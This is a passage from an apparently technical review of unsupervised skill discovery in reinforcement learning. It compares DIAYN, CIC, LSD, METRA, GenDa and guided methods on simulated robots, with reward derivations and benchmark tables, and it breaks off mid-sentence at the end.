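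EDL might work less well on a robot. The state in these mazes is only a position, but much of a robot's state describes its posture, so the autoencoder could assign most of the codes to different postures. The reward also lacks a baseline term. If the programmer reduces it to a negative squared distance, the agent again has an incentive to end episodes early.

### How skills abandon places they have found

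An agent may explore a state during training and later stop visiting it. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery via Recurrent Skill Training* (Jiang, Gao and Chen, 2022) shows how this happens on a two-by-two grid.

Two skills start in the top left corner. One goes down and then right, the other goes right and then down, and both finish in the bottom right corner. Each skill has one cell to itself, where it earns log 2, or 0.69. Both earn nothing in the bottom right corner, because a perfect discriminator gives each skill a probability of 0.5 there. Each skill can double its total from 0.69 to 1.39 by stopping in its own cell, but then neither reaches the bottom right corner. The discriminator's estimates are exactly right, so discriminator pessimism is not the cause.

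Jiang and colleagues blame the practice of training all the skills at once. Their method, ReST, trains them in turn and pays each one for visiting states that the others do not. Every skill has its own novelty network, which predicts well in states that skill visits often and badly elsewhere. If eⱼ(s) is the prediction error of skill j's network in state s, the reward for skill i is

rᵢ(s) = −log[(1/(N − 1)) Σ exp(−α eⱼ(s))],

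where the sum covers all the other skills and α sets the scale. The reward is low if even one other skill often visits the state. Unlike the discriminability reward, it has no ceiling at log N, because it continues to rise as the prediction errors grow.

Jiang and colleagues found that on the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, DIAYN and DADS tended to learn poses, while ReST learned to run, hop, crawl and do backflips. In the maze tests, giving DIAYN and DADS a separate policy network for each skill, as ReST has, made little difference. The evidence on the robots is mainly videos and plots of how far each skill travelled.

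The small grid is weaker evidence for ReST than these robots are. Once the first skill has settled in its own cell, the second earns the same reward for stopping halfway as for reaching the far corner, because the first skill avoids both cells. The second continues to the corner only because it was already going there. ReST also needs more practice than methods that train all the skills together, and it works only with a fixed list of codes.

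### Rewarding a wide spread of states

Another approach starts from the second form of mutual information, H[S] − H[S|Z]. The first term, H[S], measures state coverage, and the designer can estimate and reward it separately. APS (active pretraining with successor features) does this, as does CIC, which Laskin and colleagues introduced.

Both methods estimate the spread of states from the distance between neighbours. CIC applies this to transitions, pairs of consecutive states τ = (s, s′). An encoder turns each transition into a list of numbers h, called an embedding, and the reward is proportional to

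(1/k) Σ log‖h − hⱼ‖,

where the sum covers the k nearest embeddings in a sample of past experience. A robot that holds a pose repeats almost the same transition, so its nearest neighbours are close and the reward is low. If they move from 0.01 to 1 unit away, the reward rises by log 100, or 4.61. Doubling the distance always adds 0.69, so there is no point at which the skills are already far enough apart.

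Those distances depend on the encoder, which CIC trains together with a second encoder for the codes. The similarity of a transition and a code, f(τ, z), is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, divided by a constant. For each matching pair in a batch of B, training maximises

f(τᵢ, zᵢ) − log[(1/B) Σ exp f(τⱼ, zᵢ)].

This is a contrastive loss with its sign reversed. It pulls each code towards the transition it produced and away from the other transitions in the batch.

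CIC's derivation begins with mutual information, but its policy's reward contains only the spread term, so the policy isn't directly rewarded for making skills distinct. When Laskin and colleagues tried adding the discriminator's score to the reward, results fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 of the expert's score on Walker's tasks but from 0.74 to 0.44 on Quadruped's. Each figure averages four tasks with three random seeds. Laskin and colleagues' warning that the second form can also settle into neighbouring cells does not apply to the reward they used, because the full grid has a much wider spread than four cells. But that reward would be just as high if all four skills roamed the whole grid in the same way.

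### Scores on the benchmark

On the twelve fine-tuning tasks that Laskin and colleagues used for DIAYN, CIC had an interquartile mean score of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for DIAYN and 0.43 for APS. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the runs, and a score of 1 matches the expert. ProtoRL and APT, which reward a wide spread of states but have no skill codes, both scored 0.65.

Exploration helps on this benchmark, since two methods without any skills beat DIAYN by 0.25. But a spread term is not enough on its own, because APS has one and still scored low. It did worse than DIAYN on all four Quadruped tasks and on Walker's running task. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to its discriminator, which can handle only small codes, of about ten numbers compared with CIC's 64. CIC also did worse on Quadruped when they added a discriminator score to it, which suggests another possible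 explanation, that the reward for distinct skills cancels out much of the reward for spread.

### Energetic skills that look alike

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing State Exploration and Skill Diversity in Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, collected 1,000 states from each of eleven Walker skills per method and measured how far apart each skill's states were. On this measure of activity, APS skills scored between 0 and 2, and CIC skills scored between 8 and 10. The APS skills differed from one another but hardly moved, while the CIC skills all tended towards the same flipping motion.

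When a controller had to choose among the frozen skills, it started with a higher score using CIC's skills than using APS's, but finished with a lower one. It barely improved with CIC's skills because switching between near-identical skills achieves little. Fine-tuning doesn't reveal this problem because it uses only one skill, so CIC can do well on the benchmark even if its other skills are copies of that one.

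A small example shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose a robot has four codes and 100 possible states.

| What the robot does | Spread of states, H[S] | Distinctness, I(S;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a different pose for each code | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Tumbles through all 100 states under every code | 4.61 | 0 |
| Tumbles through 97 states under one code and holds a pose under each of the others | 2.53 | 1.39 |
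| Uses four gaits, each with 25 states of its own | 4.61 | 1.39 |

If the reward is the spread plus w times the distinctness, the four gaits score highest at any positive w, so the two aims are compatible in principle. But four separate gaits are hard to learn, and an agent that has not found them will have to use something easier, such as four poses or one shared tumble. The poses score higher than the tumble only when w is above about 2.3. When w is zero, as in CIC's reward, the shared tumble scores as well as the four gaits.

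Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Walker, where raising a fixed weight on distinctness made the skills more varied but less active. No single weight gave good results for both variety and activity. They argue that poses are an easy solution because the final state alone identifies them.

### Attempts to balance the two

Liu and colleagues' own method, ComSD, uses the first number in each code to set the weight on the reward for distinctness. The weight is zero when that number is low and rises as it increases. Some skills are therefore trained mainly to explore and others mainly to be recognisable, much as in the third row of the table. The resulting Walker skills ranged from 0 to 10 in activity, from lying still to flipping. When a controller chose among frozen skills, ComSD beat six other methods on 15 of 16 tasks.

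ComSD still produces static skills but confines them to some of the codes, which is useful if the later task might be standing still. The designer still has to tune the overall weight on distinctness for each body, and the values Liu and colleagues chose range from 0.001 for Quadruped to 1.25 for Hopper. Their fine-tuning results are about level with CIC's, but provide little evidence about the balance because the fine-tuned skill came from the region where the weight on distinctness is zero.

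*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces SD3, a method that estimates how often each skill visits each state and rewards a skill for visiting states that the other skills rarely visit. At its simplest setting, this reward is the same as the discriminability reward, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that each skill could earn it by visiting a single state of its own. They therefore add a bonus for states that are new to the skill itself. In a small environment, this bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of visits.

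In a maze with ten skills, DIAYN and DADS produced distinct paths that did not reach the far side, while CIC's paths covered the maze but were jumbled together. SD3 reached the far side with separate paths, but the result depended on the weight of its exploration bonus. A weight of 0.04 worked well. At 0 and 0.02 the agent left part of the maze unexplored, and at 0.08 the skills ended in scattered places.

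SD3's exploration bonus was also more robust to noise than CIC's. When Xiao and colleagues added random noise during unsupervised training, SD3 kept on average 86 per cent of its normal score across eight tasks, compared with 72 per cent for CIC. Noise increases the distance between states whether or not the robot moves, so a bonus based on the distance between neighbouring states can reward noise as if it were exploration.

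*Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Dave and Rueckert, 2025) keeps CIC's reward for spread and adds one for distinctness. Its method, HUSD, compares real pairs of transitions and codes with shuffled pairs, and gives a higher reward when the two sets are easier to tell apart. In a maze, a low weight on this reward left the skills' paths mixed together, as in CIC. Weights from 10 to 1,000 separated them, and weights of 10,000 or more produced tight clusters that covered less of the maze. The comparison treats points as unrelated once the distance between them is a few times a chosen width. Beyond that distance, the reward for distinctness barely increases as skills move further apart, so how far the agent travels again depends on the reward for spread.

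When a task reward is available, an agent can use it to adjust the weight on diversity. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) describes a robot that learns a task and varied skills together. The weight rises when diversity helps the task and falls when diversity interferes with it. If the weight becomes too large, each policy learns a distinct skill but none can do the task. Using the task reward avoids tuning the weight by hand, but the agent is no longer learning without a task.

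The next table gives the interquartile means from three papers that used the same twelve tasks. The BeCL method learns to recognise when two states come from the same skill. A dash means the paper did not test the method or did not give the figure in its discussion of the results.

| Method | Has skill codes? | Laskin and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Dave and Rueckert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
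| APS | Yes | 0.43 | 0.44 | – |
| APT | No | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| BeCL | Yes | – | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| CIC | Yes | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| SD3 | Yes | – | 0.77 | – |
| HUSD | Yes | – | – | 0.80 |

Each new method comes first in its own paper, but SD3 leads CIC by only 0.02, and APT's score varies by 0.08 between papers. APT is close to CIC without the codes and contrastive training, so the difference between their scores is a rough measure of what skills add. CIC scores 0.12 higher than APT in the paper that introduced CIC, about 0.07 higher in Xiao and colleagues' tests, and less than 0.01 higher in Dave and Rueckert's. On this benchmark, an agent that explores widely without skills can do almost as well as one that has learned 64-number codes.

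## Does rewarding distance travelled prevent static skills?

Rewarding distance travelled mostly prevents static skills. An agent gets no reward while it holds a pose, and robots trained this way have walked, whereas robots trained with DIAYN stood still. But the designer has to choose how to measure distance, and a poor choice produces other trivial skills. Agents trained on distance also tend to neglect slow, repetitive or delicate behaviour.

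### How LSD rewards distance

LSD begins with the objective of VIC, whose discriminator guesses the code from where an episode ends. In the continuous version that Park and colleagues analyse, the code z is a vector, and a network φ maps each state to a vector of the same length. The guess is Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states. Apart from constants, the VIC objective splits into two terms:

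−½ E‖z − Δ‖² = E[Δ·z] − ½ E‖Δ‖² + constant.

The first term grows when Δ is long and points in the same direction as z, while the second penalises the length of Δ. Their sum is greatest when Δ equals z. As with DIAYN, a slight change of posture can achieve this, and going further earns no more reward.

LSD keeps the alignment term and drops the penalty. On its own, the alignment term could grow without limit if φ simply multiplied its outputs by a million, so Park and colleagues add a constraint:

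maximise E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

The map φ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it can shrink the distance between two states but never stretch it. The method takes its name from this constraint, which spectral normalisation enforces by limiting how much each layer of the network can stretch its input. The agent can then make Δ longer only by ending further from where it began.

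For each step from s to s′, the agent receives the reward

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

These rewards telescope to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z over an episode, because each intermediate φ is added once and subtracted once. The total therefore cannot exceed the distance between the first and last states multiplied by the length of z.

Suppose one robot ends in a pose 0.01 away from its starting state and another walks to a state 10 away. Under a distance reward, the first robot can earn at most 0.01 times the length of z, while the second can earn up to 10 times the length of z, a thousand times as much. A discriminator for 50 codes can give both robots the same reward of 3.91 per step.

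The learning algorithm also discounts later rewards, so the total no longer depends only on the last state. It is a weighted average of how far the robot has moved in the direction of its code at each point in the episode. The robot therefore gets a higher total by moving far in that direction early and staying there.

### Coverage and ablations

Park and colleagues measured coverage on Ant and Humanoid by running 200 random skills and counting the one-by-one squares of floor that the robot entered, averaged over eight training runs. LSD covered more squares than all six other methods, even though the researchers had helped some of them by restricting the discriminator to the robot's horizontal position. The comparison included APS and the exploration stage of EDL, which reward a wide spread of states but did not produce the same consistent travel.

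The LSD map can also direct the agent to a goal without further training. At each step, the agent follows the code that points from φ of the current state to φ of the goal. In a test with a simple point agent, LSD reached 92 per cent of goals drawn from a square extending 80 units in each direction, although its training episodes had lasted only 10 steps. The better of two DIAYN versions reached 15 per cent. DIAYN ties its codes to particular places, whereas LSD ties them to directions, which still apply in places the agent did not reach in training.

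In an ablation on Ant, coverage fell sharply when any one of three ingredients was missing: the product with z, the difference between successive states, or the constraint on φ. In particular, adding spectral normalisation to DIAYN did not make the robot travel. DIAYN's squared-error reward still gives the discriminator a fixed target, the code itself. In two dimensions, the codes have an average length of about 1.25, so even with the constraint the states need to differ by only about that much. Ant can change its state by 1.41 just by moving each of its eight hinges by half a standard deviation.

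### When every code leads to the same place

Park and colleagues explain that LSD's reward also has a loophole, which can let all the skills collapse into one behaviour when their codes are one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has a 1 in the position of the chosen skill and zeros elsewhere, and programmers usually use one for each skill in a fixed list.

Suppose there are eight codes, and the robot walks to the same spot 10 units away under all of them. The map can assign that spot the value 3.54 in all eight coordinates. The resulting vector has length 10, so it satisfies the constraint. Every code then earns 3.54, although the robot has learned only one skill.

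LSD prevents this by centring the codes. The chosen skill's position still holds a 1, but the others hold −1/(N − 1) instead of zero, so the codes average to zero. If all the skills end in the same place, their average reward is therefore zero for any map.

Centring does not stop skills from sharing a behaviour. If four of the eight skills send the robot 10 units east and the other four send it 10 units west, the average reward can reach 4.04. With eight evenly spaced directions, it can reach at least 5.71. The agent gains from learning all eight directions, but two already give it about 70 per cent of that reward.

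With 16 centred codes, Ant learned five skills that travel, six that rotate, two that flip and three that hold a pose. HalfCheetah, with eight codes, learned to run and roll in both directions and to hold different poses. LSD therefore greatly reduces the share of static skills but does not eliminate them. A few poses may be useful in a varied set.

### Which changes should count most

Straight-line distance depends on the units of the state, whereas mutual information does not. If a programmer records one quantity in millimetres instead of metres, a change in it counts a thousand times as much. LSD trains on the same rescaled states that the researchers used to measure displacement, but putting the quantities on a common scale doesn't make them all equally worth changing.

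A robot arm can therefore ignore a nearby object under this reward too, because moving the gripper 10 centimetres adds as much distance as pushing the object 10 centimetres. LSD agents ignored the object in the tests that Park and colleagues ran for their controllability-aware method, CSD.

CSD gives more weight to changes that the agent's current skills rarely produce. A second network learns to predict the next state as a bell curve with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), a matrix describing how widely each quantity varies. CSD then defines the distance between s and s′ as

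d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)).

Suppose the gripper's movement per step has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the object's has a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres, and both have a mean of zero. Moving the gripper by 1 centimetre then counts as a distance of 1, while moving the object by 1 centimetre counts as 100. Once the agent can push the object as readily as it moves the gripper, that push also counts as 1, and the agent has reason to try something harder. Changing the units doesn't affect these distances, because it scales the movement and its standard deviation by the same factor.

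In a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle, the researchers trained each method with 16 codes and counted a task as learned if at least one of 50 sampled attempts completed it. CSD learned an average of 10 tasks, DIAYN 4, LSD 2 and DADS none. CSD's weight on the sliding cabinet peaked early in training and fell once the agent could open it, and its weights on the kettle and microwave later did the same. LSD learned fewer tasks than DIAYN, which suggests that an agent rewarded for the wrong kind of distance can do worse than one trained only to be recognisable.

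### Counting steps instead of metres

Straight-line distance is even less suitable when the state is a camera image, because a change in lighting can alter more pixels than a long walk does. *METRA* therefore measures temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to go from one state to another.

Its derivation begins by comparing two distributions. One contains the actual pairs of states and codes, and the other contains the same states and codes paired at random. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. METRA replaces it with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Distance between states thus becomes part of the objective, which an equivalent formula expresses as

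I_W(S;Z) = sup_f { E_paired[f(s,z)] − E_shuffled[f(s,z)] },

where sup_f means the largest value over all functions f that do not stretch distances.

METRA restricts f to the form φ(s)·z and looks only at the last state. With codes that average to zero, the second expectation vanishes, and the objective becomes

maximise E[Σ (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z], subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart.

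This is LSD's reward with a different constraint. The derived formula subtracts the average code from z, which explains why LSD needed centred codes.

Suppose the code has length 1 and the robot can reach a certain pose in 5 steps. However unusual the pose looks, its φ can differ from the starting state's by at most 5, so the robot earns no more than 5 for reaching it and nothing for holding it. A robot that keeps travelling for 200 steps can earn up to 200. With two-dimensional codes, the learned map followed the robot's horizontal position for Ant, which observed its joints directly, and for a Humanoid that observed only camera images.

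The camera experiments used 64 by 64 pixel images on Quadruped and Humanoid. METRA was the only method tested that learned to travel in varied directions on either body, and it did so in all eight runs. LSD, DIAYN and CIC failed, as did several methods that explore without learning skills. The researchers gave the floor a colour gradient so that the image showed the robot's location. On a plain floor, the map could not have distinguished two distant places.

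METRA also has difficulty with changes that are easy to make and hard to undo. A robot might need 5 steps to fall over and 50 to stand up again. Because the distance between two values of φ is the same in both directions, the map can place standing and lying at most 5 apart. The agent therefore can't earn more reward for getting up than for falling over.

### How much of this is still mutual information?

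*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues for a different explanation of METRA's success, which had seemed to show that researchers should abandon mutual information skill learning (MISL).

METRA enforces its constraint only on average, not on every step, because it uses a single penalty weight for all pairs of states. After 20 million steps of training on Ant, the average squared length of φ(s′) − φ(s) was 0.9884, but individual values varied widely.

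This weakens the guarantee against poses but does not remove it. Suppose every skill spends 5 steps moving into a pose and 195 steps holding it. The map can stretch each of the 5 moving steps to a length of 6.3 and still keep the average squared length over all 200 steps at 1. Each skill would then earn about 32 instead of 5, but a skill that travels steadily could still earn 200.

Zheng and colleagues next compare the way METRA trains its map with a contrastive bound on mutual information. Writing u for φ(s′) − φ(s), and z′ for a code drawn at random, the bound is the average of

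u·z − log E[exp(u·z′)].

METRA's loss for the map is provably approximately equal to this bound. METRA performed just as well with the bound itself as the loss, so it does not need the Wasserstein distance to learn a good map.

METRA's policy receives only the first part of the expression, u·z, as its reward. For a discriminator of a particular form, the whole expression is the discriminability reward, log q − log p, applied to a transition instead of a single state. The table shows the effect of this difference on the reward for moving in the direction of the code, using two equally likely codes, +1 and −1, and a one-dimensional map.

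| Movement in the map, u·z | Reward with both parts | Reward with the first part only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 100 |

With both parts, the reward has the usual upper limit of log 2, or 0.69, but removing the second part, which Zheng and colleagues call an anti-exploration term, removes that limit.

Contrastive successor features (CSF) trains the map with the mutual information bound and the policy with u·z alone. It performed about as well as METRA on most tasks, with ten runs per task. But with the second part of the bound back in the policy's reward, the agent failed to discover skills on Ant.

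The analysis supports using mutual information to train the map, but the agent failed in the ablation when its policy maximised mutual information, which is evidence against the older idea that this objective produces useful skills. Zheng and colleagues show that the policy's actual objective is a lower bound on mutual information minus a second information term, which differs substantially from what DIAYN maximises.

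The form of the map matters too. Zheng and colleagues replaced the product of z and φ(s′) − φ(s) with a more general network, and then with two functions based on distance, and performance collapsed each time. If mutual information alone explained the good results, these other ways of estimating it should have worked too. The original product differs in that its rewards telescope, so a robot can keep earning reward only if it keeps moving through the map in the same direction.

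### Early termination under a telescoping reward

A telescoping reward can be positive or negative, whereas the DIAYN reward without its baseline term is never positive. A step without progress earns zero, the same as a step after the episode has ended. An agent that falls at step k has a total reward of (φ(s_k) − φ(s₀))·z, so ending the episode helps only if continuing would lower that total.

An agent that can walk therefore has good reason to stay upright. If it moves 0.05 units per step, it earns a reward of 10 over 200 steps, while a dive that covers 2 units in 10 steps earns 2. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces these totals to 4.3 and 1.9, so walking still earns more.

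An agent that cannot yet walk earns nothing by standing still and 2 by diving, so it may first learn to throw itself in the direction of its code. Termination can make diving more rewarding. Suppose φ tracks forward speed, and a dive raises that speed by 3 units before the robot hits the floor. The robot loses those 3 units if the episode continues and its speed drops back to zero, but keeps them if the episode ends in mid-fall.

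These incentives follow from the formula, but the LSD and METRA experiments do not isolate them. *METRA* avoided the issue by not ending episodes early. But *DeepMimic* (2018), a paper on training simulated characters to copy example motions, notes that without early termination, much of the early training data shows the character struggling on the ground. A distance reward gives the agent little reason to get up, because rolling along the floor also covers distance.

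### Fast movement in one direction

Continuous LSD mostly learns to travel as far as possible. The length of a code doesn't change which behaviour is best, because doubling it doubles the reward for every behaviour. Park and colleagues found that the map learned for the Ant robot followed its horizontal position and was almost uncorrelated with its leg angles. When they increased the codes from two dimensions to as many as five, the robot still learned mainly to travel, and some of the codes sent it in the same direction.

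On a real robot, constant haste is a practical problem. Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, report that LSD and METRA learn only aggressive, high-speed movement, which would be unsafe on most hardware. Their remedy restores the length penalty that LSD removed while keeping the constraint on φ. The agent has to minimise

e = ‖N(φ(s′) − φ(s)) − z‖²,

where N is the number of steps in the episode. A long code now calls for fast movement and a short one for slow movement. The codes have lengths of up to 50 and an episode lasts 300 steps, so the longest calls for about 0.17 units per step.

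This is close to DIAYN's squared-error reward with a constraint, a combination that failed in the LSD ablation. The size of the codes is one likely reason for the different result. A robot can produce a difference of 1.25 by changing its posture, but would struggle to produce a difference of 50 without travelling.

Atanassov and colleagues used the method to control a real ANYmal, a four-legged robot, which walked accurately to chosen points without task-specific training. They also penalised wasted energy, jerky movement and unwanted contact. The constraint stops the robot from moving less than its code requires but not from moving more, so they relied on these penalties to discourage excessive speed. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) uses a weighted mixture of METRA's objective and one that matches the length of the code.

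Rewarding distance travelled also fails to encourage repetitive movements that end where they began. If a robot waves an arm and returns to its starting posture, its rewards add up to zero. With discounting, a rapid cycle earns roughly what the robot would earn by holding its average posture. Walking also repeats leg movements, but it earns a reward because the body ends up somewhere else.

### More complicated bodies

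Distance rewards have done less well on bodies with many joints. The humanoid that Rho and colleagues trained with METRA did not freeze, but its arms, legs, torso and head moved independently, in ways the researchers could not connect with any realistic task. In their imitation test for running, where a lower score means a closer match, METRA scored 140.3 and DIAYN 132.0, compared with 11.3 for ASE, which learns from recorded motion. The test favours methods trained on such recordings, but it does show that moving did not bring METRA any closer to running than DIAYN.

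*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) also reports a negative result for METRA on a humanoid, though with a different learning algorithm from the original. The paper suggests that when all the joints are about equally easy to control, the agent learns "the simplest way to display diverse behaviors". Researchers explained DIAYN's poses in much the same way. A distance reward reduces the reward for holding a pose, but the agent still learns whatever earns reward most easily.

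Some of METRA's failures come from the learning process rather than the reward. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes. First, the agent learns from stored episodes labelled with old codes, but the map keeps changing, so a code that once meant "north" may later mean "east". Second, the policy receives the robot's absolute position as input, so a skill learned at the centre of the arena may fail elsewhere.

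The GenDa method relabels each stored episode with the direction the robot travelled according to the current map. This can cause collapse in a new way, because the map could assign every episode the same direction and still match all the labels. GenDa therefore adds a penalty when the episodes in a batch point in similar directions. It also trains the policy on a summary of the state that leaves out what the map already captures, such as position.

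After unsupervised training, the researchers froze the skills and trained a controller to choose among them to reach random goals. The table shows the share of goals reached, averaged over four runs. The robots observed numerical states, not images.

| Body | Starting point | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Fixed | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid | Random | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
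| Quadruped | Fixed | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped | Random | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog | Fixed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Dog | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Fish | Fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

On Quadruped, METRA matches GenDa when the robot starts from its usual place, so its skills do travel. But it loses almost all of its success when the starting point varies. On Dog, which has 38 action dimensions, METRA and CSF reach almost no goals from any starting point. We can't tell from these scores whether the dog stood still or thrashed about. GenDa succeeds with the same kind of telescoping reward, so the reward itself does not make the task impossible.

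GenDa still favours large movements. Park and colleagues acknowledge in the GenDa paper that maximising temporal distance hinders the small, precise movements needed to handle objects. For example, a designer may need a robot hand to turn a screw by a few degrees, which barely moves the hand.

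## Can people tell the agent which differences matter?

People can tell the agent which differences matter, sometimes with very little information. An Ant trained with DIAYN learns nothing but poses when its discriminator observes the whole body, but it learns to run in different directions when the discriminator observes only horizontal velocity. People can also guide an agent with written descriptions, recorded motions or labels. Guidance rules out some useful behaviour along with the useless poses, and a robot can still satisfy some forms of guidance by standing still.

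### Choosing what the discriminator observes

Eysenbach and colleagues included the simplest kind of guidance in the original DIAYN paper. They replaced q(z|s) with q(z|f(s)), where f is a function the designer chooses. For example, f might return only the position of the robot's centre of mass. The reward becomes

r = log q(z|f(s)) − log p(z).

The policy still observes the full state because it needs the joint angles to control the body. An invertible function would leave mutual information unchanged, but this one is not invertible because it gives every pose at the same spot the same value. The discriminator therefore cannot distinguish fifty poses held at the starting point, and they earn about zero reward. The maximum reward is still log N, but the robot now has to change its position to approach it.

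Sharma and colleagues did the same with DADS on Ant. They restricted the network that predicts the next state to the robot's horizontal coordinates, and called this the x-y prior. They also gave the prior to DIAYN's discriminator, and reported that DIAYN needed it to learn a competitive set of navigation skills. A good DIAYN result on Ant may therefore depend on the designer choosing what the discriminator sees.

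With the prior, DIAYN's skills moved the robot around, but they were still unreliable. When Sharma and colleagues ran the same skill repeatedly, the robot's position varied much more under DIAYN than under DADS, although both had the prior. A higher-level controller could steer the robot to a goal by choosing among the DADS skills, but not among the DIAYN skills.

### How much the choice of features matters

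Gu and colleagues measured the effect of feature selection in BRAXLINES. They trained DIAYN with eight codes, giving the discriminator either selected velocities or the full observation. They estimated the mutual information between skills and states by sorting the visited states into bins and comparing the spread over all skills with the average spread within each skill. With eight codes, mutual information cannot exceed log 8, or 2.08 nats. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

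| Body | Selected velocities | Full observation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.815 | 0.490 |
| Ant | 1.115 | 0.034 |
| Humanoid | 0.927 | 0.071 |

According to the appendix, the selected features were horizontal velocities, and the researchers evaluated both agents on those same velocities. The test therefore favours the agent that had a reason to control them. An Ant with eight distinct poses could reach the maximum mutual information over its full state and still score close to zero on this test. The score of 0.034 is good evidence that the codes hardly affected how the robot travelled, but it does not show that the agent failed at its own objective.

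On HalfCheetah, the robot varied its speed even when its score was low. The spread of its velocities was 5.52 nats with the full observation and 5.16 with the selected feature, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. However, its speed depended mainly on the code only when it was trained with the selected feature.

Gu and colleagues also estimated mutual information between the code and each of the first 30 quantities in Ant's state, which revealed a drawback of selecting features. When the agent was trained only on velocities, its codes had less influence over the torso's height and some of its rotation angles than when it was trained on the full state. The torso's height varied more when the robot ran, but this variation did not depend on the code.

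A position prior has a similar drawback. Crouching, waving a leg and turning on the spot all happen at the same coordinates, so the agent gets no reward for making them different. Two gaits that follow the same route at the same speed also count as one skill. This doesn't matter to a designer who wants a robot that travels, but a robot that must crawl under a table needs skills that differ in height.

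Cui and colleagues avoid having to discard features by giving each group its own discriminator. One observes linear and angular velocity, another the direction of gravity relative to the body, and a third the joint angles and speeds. The reward is

r = ⅓ Σ log qᵢ(z|oᵢ) − log p(z),

where oᵢ is the part of the observation that discriminator i receives. A skill earns the full reward only if all three discriminators recognise it, so the robot can't rely on its joints alone. This is the agent that achieved the widest state coverage in their quadruped experiment.

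### Describing the differences in words

A fixed list of features cannot express an instruction such as "reach the object first, then move it". In *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (LGSD), Rho and colleagues use a language model to define the distance between states. The method has four steps.

1. A simple program turns the numbers in a state into a sentence.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, rewrites that sentence according to the designer's prompt.
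3. A second network turns the description into a list of numbers, e(s).
4. The distance between two states is 1 − cos(e(s), e(s′)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

LGSD then uses a distance reward like METRA's, with a map φ whose output cannot change by more than this distance in one step. If a movement leaves the description unchanged, the distance is zero and the agent gets no reward for it.

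Rho and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that started as far as possible from a cube. Their prompt asked for a description of the gap between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and then of how far the cube had moved. Across 200 randomly chosen skills, the arm pushed the cube an average of 0.5 metres, five times as far as with the next best method. DIAYN and DADS failed to manipulate the cube.

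The other methods received the full observation and no hint about the cube, so the experiment is better evidence that guidance helps than that language does. A baseline that observed only the cube's position would have been a closer comparison. The prompt also resembles a reward that an engineer might write for pushing, with one stage for approaching the object and another for moving it. But it doesn't specify the direction of the push, so one prompt can produce many skills.

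### Showing the agent examples

Words may not be precise enough to guide a humanoid with many joints. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, also by Rho and colleagues, starts from 20 recorded human motions, which cover walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching.

Before the humanoid moves at all, the researchers train an encoder μ(s) that turns each state into a direction, represented by a vector of length 1. Training pulls states from the same recording towards one direction and pushes other recordings away from it. The average direction of a recording m becomes its code, z_m. The DIAYN reward then reduces to

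r = C + κ μ(s)·z_m,

where C and κ are constants. The reward is highest when the humanoid's state resembles the recording. In some episodes the agent receives the code of a recording and learns to imitate it. In others it receives a random direction, which may lie between recordings, and has to find a behaviour that fits.

The data contained only one recording of a sidestep, to the right. After training, codes close to that recording's code produced sidesteps that turned by different amounts, so the humanoid could sidestep in many directions. In a later test, it had to reach random goals while sidestepping or moving backwards, and only this method reliably produced the required style of movement.

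Rho and colleagues built on DIAYN because METRA's reward does not suit repeating motions. Walking is a repeating motion here because the state leaves out global position. DIAYN's reward does not have this problem, and the recordings give its discriminator information about which differences look like human movement.

### Labelling what the agent does

Recordings are of little use if nobody has a body like the robot's, but a person can instead watch the robot practise and label what it does. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask the labeller to name the type of behaviour in a short segment, such as running or jumping, or to mark the segment as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. Part of each skill's code specifies one relevant type, and the agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the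 probability that the network assigns to that type. This reward is added to those for exploring and for making the skills distinct, and its weight grows from zero as labels accumulate.

The labelling sessions also show that exploring robots seldom do anything relevant. With randomly chosen segments, only 15 per cent of Quadruped's labels and 2 per cent of Hopper's fell into a relevant category. When Hussonnois and colleagues used the network's predictions to select segments instead, more than half of the labels were relevant for every robot.

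After fine-tuning on tasks for four simulated bodies, their method was significantly more likely than not to beat each rival. But a program supplied the 1,400 labels, and the relevant categories were the test tasks, so the agent practised with a good deal of information about what it would later have to do. The researchers did the labelling themselves only for a point moving in a circular room, where 400 labels took them about 20 minutes.

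Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, use far fewer labels, typically 40 segments of 20 steps, each marked good, neutral or bad. They multiply METRA's reward by a weight w(s):

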